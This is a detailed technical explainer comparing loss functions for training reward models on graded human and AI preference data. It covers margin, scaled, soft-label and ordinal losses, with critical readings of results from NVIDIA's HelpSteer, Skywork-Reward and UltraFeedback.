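The data determine each threshold by how often raters choose a grade above it. Suppose 100 pairs all have a gap of 1. Raters call the first response at least slightly better in 62 of them, at least better in 38, and much better in 12. The log odds of these shares are 0.49, −0.49 and −1.99. Subtracting each from the gap gives thresholds of 0.51, 1.49 and 2.99, so the interval for "better" is about one and a half times as wide as the one for "slightly better".

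### The margin loss as "at least this grade"

The probability that the perceived difference exceeds m is σ(Δ − m). The margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), is therefore the negative log-probability that the rater gives at least the grade whose lower threshold is m. Meta's large margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to an ordinal model with thresholds at those values and their negatives. In this model, when two responses score equally and m = 3, raters call each one "significantly better" 5% of the time, and the 90% of probability that seemed to be missing belongs to the weaker grades.

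But a rater who answers "better" has also declined to answer "much better", and the margin loss ignores that. To see the effect on training, write u = σ(Δ − a) and v = σ(Δ − b). The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of the ordinal loss, −log(u − v), is

−[u(1 − u) − v(1 − v)] / (u − v) = u + v − 1

This is zero halfway between the two thresholds and positive beyond that point, where training pulls the scores back together. The table compares the two losses for a "better" pair, with thresholds of 1.5 and 3 and a margin of 1.5:

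| Reward gap Δ | Ordinal loss | Its slope | Margin loss | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −0.77 | 1.70 | −0.82 |
| 2.25 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.39 | −0.32 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 0.66 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| 6 | 3.31 | 0.94 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

When the gap between the two scores is zero, the margin loss and the ordinal loss have almost the same effect. At a gap of 6, the margin loss is close to zero, while the ordinal loss pushes the scores together with a gradient of magnitude 0.94, close to its maximum of 1. Only the strongest grade has no upper threshold, so its ordinal loss is exactly a margin loss and doesn't push the scores together.

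Developers can't learn margins by minimizing the margin loss, because lowering the margin m reduces the loss on every pair and training would send m toward minus infinity. The ordinal loss can learn its thresholds because each one is the top of one grade and the bottom of the next, so moving it reduces the loss on pairs in one grade and increases it on pairs in the other.

The ordinal model also fits divided raters poorly. Suppose 75% call A much better and 25% call B much better. With outer thresholds at ±3, the best-fitting gap is 3.70, the same as with a margin of 3. At that gap, the model predicts that 96% of raters prefer A at least slightly. It can't represent strong opinions on both sides with few in between, because it assumes the same thresholds and the same amount of noise for every pair.

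### Ties as a special case

With just two thresholds, −α and α, there are three possible answers:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ − α)

P(tie) = σ(Δ + α) − σ(Δ − α)

P(second preferred) = σ(−Δ − α)

Writing each response's worth as pᵢ = e^(rᵢ) and setting φ = e^α turns the first line into

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + φpⱼ)

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published this extension of the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. Agresti (1992) describes it as a way to allow a "no preference" answer. *A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) interprets the threshold as a judge's inability to tell two items apart. If the threshold α is zero, φ is 1 and the model gives ties zero probability.

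Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, built a variant of DPO on this model. They show that a pair with a clear winner has the loss −log σ(Δ − α). The margin α is the same for every such pair, and it appears even though nobody graded the strength of the preference. For a tied pair, the slope of the loss is zero when the scores are equal, and training shrinks any gap in either direction.

*Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) extends the approach to more than three answers, which express the strength of a preference, and includes models with ties as special cases. This statistical model is much older than the work of Afsharrad and colleagues, so their claim to the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences can only concern its use with language models.

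### Training the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues adjust the thresholds and the reward model together by gradient descent. They compute each threshold by adding a positive step to the one below, which keeps the thresholds in order.

Without a further restriction, the thresholds can grow without limit. For a pair graded "better" with a reward gap of 2.25, midway between thresholds of 1.5 and 3, the model assigns the recorded grade a probability of 36%. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises this to 64%, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 99.9%, because the noise becomes small relative to the interval. The paper proves that when every training pair lies in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it.

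Real grades conflict, so some pairs fall in the wrong interval. The loss on these pairs grows roughly in proportion to the multiplier, which discourages the multiplier from growing. But in an unrestricted run on HelpSteer3, the thresholds kept growing throughout. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Because rewards and thresholds share a scale, the penalty keeps the rewards bounded too.

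The remedy brings back some manual tuning. Afsharrad and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 10 and settled on values between 0.1 and 5, depending on the model and dataset. Since λ pulls the thresholds toward zero, the learned distances partly depend on that choice. With λ = 0.1, the thresholds moved in sudden jumps between stable periods, and the researchers did not evaluate checkpoints saved during the jumps.

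They also tested the all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro proposed for ordinal data in 2005. It treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question:

all-threshold loss = Σ −log σ(±(Δ − ζ))

The sign is plus for thresholds below the recorded grade and minus for those above it. In the example, the gap for a "better" pair should exceed the first five thresholds and stay below the sixth. Each of the first five terms is a margin loss, and the sixth limits the gap.

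The all-threshold loss rises with the number of thresholds on the wrong side of the gap. If a rater selects −3 by mistake for a pair with a large positive gap, the gradients of all six terms have the same sign and add up to a magnitude of almost 6. The magnitude of the ordinal loss's gradient can't exceed 1. The published formula for the all-threshold loss also assigns "about equal" and "slightly better" to the same interval, which contradicts the paper's probability model. If the code has the same error, it would have put this loss at a disadvantage in the tests.

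### Should the thresholds be symmetric?

Swapping the two responses should turn a 2 into a −2 and change nothing else. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if raters behave this way, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero. The probability of a 3 at a gap of r is σ(r − ζ₃), and the probability of a −3 at a gap of −r is σ(ζ₋₃ + r). These must be equal for every r, which requires ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃. The same argument then applies to the inner thresholds.

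The symmetric version learns three thresholds instead of six, and it usually produced the more accurate reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. But NVIDIA's raters chose the second response more often, mainly in the weakest grade. If reading order caused this, separate thresholds could account for the effect so that it doesn't distort the rewards.

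Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the asymmetric version's weaker results, because that version adds only three numbers to a model with billions of parameters. All the experiments used one random seed, so chance or less stable optimization could explain the difference.

### How well the model predicts grades

Learned thresholds also let the reward model predict a grade for a new pair. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. For comparison, they trained reward models with the margin loss, the scaled loss and soft labels, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

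| Training method | Exact grade | Within one level | Within two levels | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal loss, thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

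These figures can be compared with a baseline that always answers "about equal". In the full HelpSteer2 data, about 22% of pairs have a grade of zero and another 33% have a grade of 1 or −1. If the held-out pairs have the same mix, the baseline would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The jointly trained model clearly beats the baseline, though by less than it appears from the table. The other three models do worse than the baseline on both measures.

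Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that fitting thresholds after training can't recover what joint training learns. But their procedure put the later fitting at a disadvantage, because they fitted the thresholds on the same pairs they had used to train the reward models for five epochs. A model's gaps tend to be wider on such pairs than on new ones. The margin-loss model was within one level on 77.8% of the training pairs but 48.7% of the held-out ones. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs, with one extra parameter to rescale the gaps, would be a fairer test.

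The jointly trained model also did much better on its training data, where it predicted 60.2% of grades exactly.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, about 85% within one level, from validation data for HelpSteer3, where exact accuracy was about 55%. The researchers used validation data to select checkpoints, and the two datasets differ in ways that affect the score. Fewer than 6% of HelpSteer3 records are ties, and most of its English and code verdicts cluster around "better". A model that always answers "better" for the response it scores higher is within one level whenever it picks the right winner, because "slightly better" and "much better" are each one step away. The 85% may therefore mostly reflect how often the model picks the winner.

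The labels also limit what we can learn about raters from the thresholds. The ordinal model describes one person choosing one grade, but each HelpSteer grade is a rounded average of several people's answers after NVIDIA removed outliers. A learned threshold therefore reflects that processing as well as how raters use the words for each grade.

### Errors in the grades

To test how the ordinal loss copes with bad labels, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the HelpSteer2 grades in two ways. One moved a grade up or down by one level with equal probability, and the other replaced it with a random grade. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 comparisons:

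| Share of grades corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every grade by one level made almost no difference. The researchers call this noise systematic and say the thresholds absorb it. But the errors go in both directions equally often, so they don't represent a rater who consistently exaggerates. They also never reverse a winner, since a 1 can become a 0 or a 2 but not a −1.

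If blurring every grade does not lower accuracy, the exact grades may contribute little to picking the winner. Accuracy was also almost four points higher with all the grades moved than with 75% moved. Since more noise should not raise accuracy, chance alone can probably shift these averages by several points.

Random replacement is more harmful because it often changes the winner. When a pair has a winner, three of the seven possible grades favour the wrong response, so replacing half the grades reverses about 21% of winners. With 25% random grades, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 3.9 points from the clean baseline. Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance at this level matches the baseline, which is true on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. They did not repeat the tests with other losses, so the results don't show that the ordinal loss is unusually robust.

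### Defining a grade as a share of the population

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* assigns a number to each grade in advance and proposes instructions that make raters use the grades accordingly. Its suggested guideline defines "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would consider the response better. Developers can then use 0.75 as the target in the soft-label loss without learning any thresholds.

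This would settle whether a grade refers to the size of a difference or to expected agreement. It would also make the raters' task harder, since they would have to estimate other people's opinions. The paper's condition allows individual estimates to be wrong as long as they are right on average. The paper cites Francis Galton's 1907 account of a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones, so if most raters overestimate how many people share their taste, the average will be too high.

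The experiments did not test the guideline on people. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the researchers generated labels from it with two, three or five levels. If the probability was 0.8, for example, the three-level label was "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, which averages to 0.8. They then trained two small models, five times for each kind of label, and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

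| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, going from two levels to five added less than half a point. The simulated grades met the paper's condition by design, so human grades may help less than these did.

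A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the clear preferences with ties raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma but barely changed it for Llama. Larger shares had no consistent effect. Training only on ties failed because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same reward.

The paper rejects Rao and Kupper's model for reward modeling because a reward model doesn't need to predict ties, and because a five-level version would add three parameters that are hard to tune together. A later method by Afsharrad and colleagues partly addresses the tuning problem by learning the thresholds during training, but developers still have to tune λ and a separate learning rate for the thresholds.

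### A distribution of ratings for each response

In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), "ordinal" refers to the rating of a single response. The reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which it takes from the language model's probabilities for those digits. Training needs only to know which response won. The predicted probability of that choice is the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating:

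P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen = s) · P(rejected < s)

Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 6, while the rejected one has a 70% chance of scoring 5 and a 30% chance of scoring 7. An 8 always wins and a 6 wins 70% of the time, so the probability that the chosen response scores higher is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If a response divides raters, its score distribution can have one peak at 2 and another at 8, whereas an ordinary reward model can give it only one score.

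Preferences alone still don't determine how far apart two ratings should be. Training pushes the ratings of chosen responses toward 9 and rejected ones toward 1, the ends of the scale. The researchers therefore label the quality of each response as "bad" (1 to 3), "normal" (4 to 6) or "good" (7 to 9). Confining ratings to these ranges would separate good responses from bad ones by at least four points, but it would remove any benefit from widening the gap further. To restore that benefit, the researchers enlarge the target region, a method they call region flooding.

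On a test of role-play responses, they compared this approach with the Bradley-Terry loss, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are the share of pairs ranked correctly:

| Method | Role-play training data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| Margin loss | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| Rating distribution | 71.3% | 74.4% |
| Rating distribution with quality labels | 72.1% | 75.8% |

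Without quality labels, the rating distribution did 0.3 points better than the margin loss in one setting and 0.9 points worse in the other. With the labels, it did better in both, by 1.1 and 0.5 points.

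## Controlled comparisons of the losses

To test whether strength grades help, researchers can train several reward models on the same pairs and change only the loss. NVIDIA did this with human grades. Compared with the plain loss, the scaled loss raised scores by about one point, and the margin loss did little or no better. Other researchers have compared the plain loss with alternatives that use no grades, or compared several ways of using grades with one another. Most of the differences are small enough that a second training run could reverse them.

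### Three losses on NVIDIA's data

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA compared the losses by training reward models on 6,766 graded pairs, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. It repeated the comparison starting from a reward model it had already trained to predict absolute helpfulness ratings.

The scores below are accuracies on RewardBench. The overall score is the mean of four category scores. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one, Safety pairs refusals with compliant answers, and Reasoning covers math and code.

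| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Language model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Language model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Rating-trained model | None (before further training) | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Rating-trained model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
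| Rating-trained model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Rating-trained model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss performed best from both starting points. It was the only loss that improved on the rating-trained model, which scored 93.0 before preference training. NVIDIA concludes that the scaled loss uses the preference-strength grades most effectively.

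From the first starting point, the models trained with the plain and margin losses have the same average score, but the margin model was 4.1 points better on Safety and 3.1 points worse on Reasoning. On Reasoning, the scaled loss was 1.9 points worse than the plain loss from one starting point and 1.3 points better from the other. Its most consistent gain over the plain loss was on Chat-Hard, at 3.2 and 2.8 points.

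The main gain is hard to interpret because it is on Chat-Hard, where three of the six subsets use GPT-4's judgments as the correct answers. In NVIDIA's comparison of its best model with a leading competitor, the two scored within about two points of each other on the human-labelled subsets, but NVIDIA's model was 11 to 19 points behind on the GPT-4 subsets. NVIDIA does not break down the three losses' scores this way, so the scaled loss may have improved agreement with people, with GPT-4 or with both.

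### Could chance explain a one-point gain?

By the same calculation as for Meta's test set, an accuracy of 92% on 2,985 comparisons has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points.

The true standard error is slightly higher, about 0.6 points, because the overall score weights each category equally even though their sizes differ (358 comparisons in Chat, 456 in Chat-Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning). Most of the error comes from Chat-Hard.

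If two models share half of their errors, the standard error of the difference between them is also about 0.6 points. The scaled loss's leads of 1.2 and 1.0 points over the plain loss are then each slightly under two standard errors, and its 0.7-point lead over the margin loss from the rating-trained model is just over one standard error. The two leads over the plain loss are not independent evidence, because they come from the same pairs and the same test.

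Training adds variation that these figures leave out. NVIDIA later found 42 prompts in its data that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. After it removed them and retrained its scaled model, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. NVIDIA reasonably takes this as a sign that the overlap hardly mattered, but it also means that nearly identical runs can differ by 0.4 points. The five runs per setting in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* give a better idea of this variation, but only for simulated grades.

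NVIDIA's tuning may also have affected the comparison. For each loss, NVIDIA tried learning rates of 1e-6, 2e-6 and 3e-6, considered up to four checkpoints per run, and reported the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score. Selecting on the test set inflates all the scores but doesn't obviously favour one loss, since each had the same number of attempts. However, when training started from the language model, the plain loss did best at 3e-6, the highest rate tried, while the other two did best at 2e-6. An even higher rate might have improved the plain loss's score and narrowed the gap.

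Changing how NVIDIA filtered the raters' answers had as large an effect as changing the loss. The scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when NVIDIA included the pairs on which raters differed by more than two grades, and to 92.3 when it also used every rater's answer instead of the three most similar.

### Margins without grades

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight losses on about 80,000 pairs using Google's Gemma-2-27B language model. Another reward model had chosen the winner in nearly three quarters of the pairs. None of the losses used strength grades, and those with a margin m used the same margin for every pair.

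| Loss | Formula | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | 93.8 |
| Plain with temperature | −log σ(Δ / T) | 93.7 |
| Focal | −(1 − σ(Δ))^γ · log σ(Δ) | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 · max(σ(Δ) − 0.5, 0))^γ · log σ(Δ) | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | −(σ(Δ)^(1−t) − 1) / (1 − t), with t below 0 | 92.9 |
| Squared error with margin | (Δ − m)² | 92.3 |
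| Separate cross-entropy | −log σ(chosen score) − log(1 − σ(rejected score)) | 87.6 |

The focal loss gives more weight to pairs that are difficult for the model. The hinge loss is zero once the gap reaches m, while the squared error also penalizes gaps larger than m. The squared error therefore trains the model toward the same gap whether one response is slightly or vastly better, which may be why it did worse than the hinge loss.

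Separate cross-entropy did worst. Its accuracy on Chat was 74.9%, compared with 95.8% for the plain loss. It trains every chosen response toward a positive score and every rejected one toward a negative score, regardless of the prompt, but the rejected answer to an easy question may be better than the chosen answer to a hard one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss works best. The results at the bottom of the table support this, but the differences at the top are tiny, and three more correct answers in Chat would have put the focal loss first. The temperature T only changes the units of the scores, since a model can cancel it by multiplying every score by T. Training with the plain loss and training with its temperature version are therefore nearly repeat runs of each other, yet their Chat scores differ by 1.5 points.

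When Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, the scores of their two reward models rose by 0.5 and 0.6 points. For comparison, four of the seven alternative losses scored within half a point of the plain loss. For some of the safety data, Liu and colleagues also kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. If they trained that version with the plain loss, this selection may have slightly favored the plain loss.

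The experiment suggests that a margin does not help merely by widening gaps. It cannot show whether a margin that varies with the strength grade would help.

### Comparing ways of using grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which covers chat, math, code and safety at three levels of difficulty. The table gives overall accuracy in percent for the three methods with values set in advance and for the ordinal loss with symmetric thresholds.

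| Test | Training data | Language model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
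| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

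These results only partly support the paper's claim that its ordinal methods consistently match or exceed the alternatives. The symmetric version has the highest score in seven of these 12 rows, and one of the simpler methods leads in the other five. Over all the rows, the symmetric version averages 71.1% in these runs, compared with 69.4% for the scaled loss, 69.1% for the margin loss and 66.8% for soft labels. The paper's other two ordinal methods, one with asymmetric thresholds and one with the all-threshold loss, average 67.6% and 68.0% respectively, below both the margin and the scaled loss.

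Some of the differences are almost certainly due to chance. The Mistral and Zephyr checkpoints are nearly duplicates, since both are Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat conversations. Yet with HelpSteer2, soft labels scored 69.4% on RewardBench from one checkpoint and 80.7% from the other, while most of the other methods differed by one to three points. Afsharrad and colleagues describe scores from 80.8% to 84.6% as not meaningfully different when they discuss noisy labels. By that standard, the ordinal loss clearly beats the best simpler method in only one of the six RewardBench rows.

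The strongest evidence for the ordinal loss comes from averaging each trained model's results on the two tests. On this average, the ordinal loss beats the margin loss in all six combinations of language model and dataset. If the two losses were equally good, the ordinal loss would win all six about 2% of the time. But two of the language models are nearly the same, so there are effectively fewer than six independent trials.

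Afsharrad and colleagues also tuned the ordinal loss more than the others. They chose the strength of its threshold penalty separately for each model and dataset, but report no search over the margins, weights or target probabilities of the other losses. The penalty also restrains the reward scores, which may have helped over the eight epochs of training. NVIDIA found that its reward models overfitted after one epoch on a similar number of pairs. Adding a penalty on the scores to the margin and scaled losses would show whether the ordinal loss's advantage came from its thresholds or from the restraint on the scores.

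The largest omission is the plain loss, which doesn't appear in either of the paper's main results tables. Without it, the tables can help a developer choose among methods that use grades, but they can't show that using grades works better than ignoring them.

### Error counts that don't fit the table

Afsharrad and colleagues compare the ordinal loss with the plain loss in a separate analysis of RewardBench errors. They trained a model with each loss on HelpSteer2, starting from Llama. The plain-loss model made 433 errors and the ordinal-loss model made 282, a reduction of 35%.

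The second number conflicts with the accuracy table. With 282 errors in 2,985 comparisons, the ordinal model would be right 90.6% of the time, but the table gives an average of 84.3%. The averaging method can't explain the difference. The model's category scores are 94.1% in Chat, 72.8% in Chat-Hard and 89.7% in Safety, which amount to about 221 errors. That leaves 61 errors for the 1,431 Reasoning comparisons, an accuracy of about 96%, but the table reports 80.4%. Even if all 61 errors were in math, where RewardBench gives each comparison more weight than in code, the Reasoning score would be 93%.

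The paper gives two sets of RM-Bench results for what appears to be the same ordinal model, with 48.7% on the hardest comparisons in one and 41.8% in the other. The error analysis may therefore have used a different checkpoint from the one in the table. If so, the two error counts could still be a fair comparison with each other, but the 35% reduction shouldn't be combined with the table's accuracies.

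Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors, meaning how much higher the model scored the wrong response. The errors averaged 3.83 with the plain loss and 0.50 with the ordinal loss, and the largest were about 20 and about 2.5, respectively. They conclude that the ordinal model makes its mistakes with low confidence, on truly ambiguous pairs.

A difference in scale alone could produce nearly the same figures. Dividing all the plain-loss model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6, without changing which response it scores higher in any pair. The threshold penalty favors a smaller scale in the ordinal model. In a run on HelpSteer3 with this penalty, chosen responses in the evaluation data scored roughly 0 to 2 and rejected ones −1 to −2.

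Scale does matter if someone reads the gaps as probabilities. A gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction means that the plain-loss model gave the wrong response a 98% chance of winning, which is badly overconfident. But rescaling the gaps by one constant, fitted on held-out pairs, could correct this. To show that the ordinal model's errors are milder even after rescaling, Afsharrad and colleagues would need to compare its gaps on pairs it ranks wrongly with its typical gap on pairs it ranks correctly.

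### A test that scores the gap

RewardBench and RM-Bench check only which response gets the higher score. A model that gives a slightly better response a lead of 0.1 gets the same credit as one that gives it a lead of 10. If strength grades mainly improve the sizes of the score gaps, these benchmarks will not measure the benefit.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In five of its six categories, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The Ties score depends partly on whether every correct answer beats every wrong one and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

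Suppose one model scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.6 and a wrong answer at 1.0. The two correct answers are 0.4 apart and green is 1.6 above the wrong answer, so the gaps are sensible. A second model scores the same answers at 3.0, 1.5 and 1.0. Its order is also right, but the gap between the correct answers is 1.5, while green is only 0.5 above the wrong answer. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes neither result, so this test avoids the problem with raw error sizes.

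This is close to what reward models should learn from strength grades, so a comparison of the plain, margin and scaled losses on Ties would be informative. Ties has only 102 prompts, so the comparison would need large differences or repeated runs. If each prompt were scored as right or wrong, a score of 80% would have a standard error of four percentage points.

A lead on the original RewardBench may also disappear on other tests. Liu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model scored 93.8 on RewardBench, but *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports scores between 56.6 and 60.2 for it on three other tests. That paper also reports an average that excludes RewardBench because of known contamination, and the model ranks last on it among the nine public models listed. On RewardBench 2, however, the model scores 75.8 and is among the stronger models. The ranking of the losses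 could easily change between tests too, since the losses differ by much less than these models do.

### From reward model to language model

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model. Neither Afsharrad and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their losses by the quality of the resulting language models. Liu and colleagues later reached a RewardBench score of 96.8 with more carefully selected data, but withheld that model, partly because they could not tell whether the score reflected a better training signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

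NVIDIA trained language models by reinforcement learning with an improved version of its scaled-loss reward model, not with its plain-loss or margin-loss models. It made the improved version by extrapolation, extending the change in weights from the rating-trained model to the scaled model by about half. This raised the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 94.1, after a search over 28 extrapolation factors. NVIDIA did not extrapolate from the plain or margin models because neither had improved on the rating-trained model.

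NVIDIA also trained a language model with an older reward model for comparison. All three tests below use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and higher scores are better.

| Reward model | Training algorithm | RewardBench | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original language model) | None | n/a | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Older model | PPO | 88.8 | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 |
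| Scaled loss with extrapolation | PPO | 94.1 | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| Scaled loss with extrapolation | REINFORCE | 94.1 | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

With PPO, the more accurate reward model produced a better language model on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, and about the same result on MT Bench. But the two reward models are 5.3 points apart on RewardBench, several times the difference made by the choice of loss. They also differ in their training data and underlying language model, and only the newer one benefited from a second round of PPO. Switching from PPO to REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, raised the Arena Hard score by 26.4 points with the same reward model.

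Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with results when the reward model picked the best of several responses. The scores were helpful but less decisive for PPO, where results could get much worse if the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being trained. This could explain part of NVIDIA's result, because the better reward model started from the same Llama 3.1 model as the language model, while the older one started from Llama 3.

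## Margins computed from separate ratings by people or AI judges

In many datasets, people or AI judges gave each response an absolute rating instead of grading comparisons between responses. Developers compute a preference strength for each pair by subtracting one rating from the other. This makes good use of the ratings, since four rated responses to a prompt form six pairs. The method assumes that a two-point difference means about the same as a rater's "better" in a direct comparison, and the evidence for that is mixed.

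### From two ratings to a loss

Suppose an AI judge rates one response 4 out of 5 and another 2. The first becomes the preferred response, and the difference is 2. How the developer uses this difference depends on the loss. For a margin, dividing it by the largest possible difference, 4, gives −log σ(Δ − 0.5). For a weight, it can stay as it is, which gives −2 · log σ(Δ). For a soft label, the developer multiplies it by a constant, say 0.5, and applies the logistic function, which gives a target probability of σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

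The table shows how hard each loss pushes the two scores apart. A negative value means that it pulls them together.

| Reward gap Δ | Margin of 0.5 | Weight of 2 | Target of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.22 |

The soft label follows the ratings most closely. Its loss is lowest when Δ is half the difference between the ratings, which is 1 for this pair. A reward model that scored every response at half its rating would therefore fit all the pairs exactly. A developer who wants that result could train the model to predict the ratings directly, as NVIDIA did for its rating-trained model.

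Subtraction still has the advantage of canceling anything that raises or lowers both ratings equally. If a lenient judge gives 5 and 3 where a strict one gives 3 and 1, the difference is 2 in both cases. But subtraction can't correct for a judge that uses only part of the scale, and it combines the errors of two ratings. If each rating has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is as large as the smallest nonzero difference between whole-number ratings.

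### UltraFeedback and UltraRM

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate responses to 63,967 prompts. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote responses. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Its instructions described what each score meant and required a reason for every rating.

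Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 all four responses in one prompt to keep its standard the same for each, so these ratings are not fully separate. For a question about when to take vitamin D supplements, GPT-4 rated the responses 3, 4, 5 and 5 for instruction following. Two of the six pairs differ by 2, three differ by 1, and one is a tie. A response's final score is the average of its ratings on the four aspects. This average can take 17 values, in steps of a quarter point, instead of five, which breaks some ties.

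Cui and colleagues used these scores and Meta's margin loss to train UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters. The margin is the difference between the two scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, the range of Meta's small margins. They rescaled it because they also trained on datasets with other scales, and mismatched scales could have made training unstable. UltraFeedback supplied 45% of the 749,702 training pairs. Pairs from datasets that recorded only the winner had a margin of zero, so the loss treated a preference of unknown strength like a near-tie.

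On four sets of human preferences, UltraRM chose the same response as people 71.0% of the time on average. A second version, trained on single overall scores that GPT-4 gave while seeing one response at a time, reached 69.9%. Most of the loss was on the WebGPT dataset, where accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0%. Cui and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was more precise when it rated separate aspects, or more consistent when it could see all four responses. Both versions used the margin, so the comparison can't show whether the margin helped.

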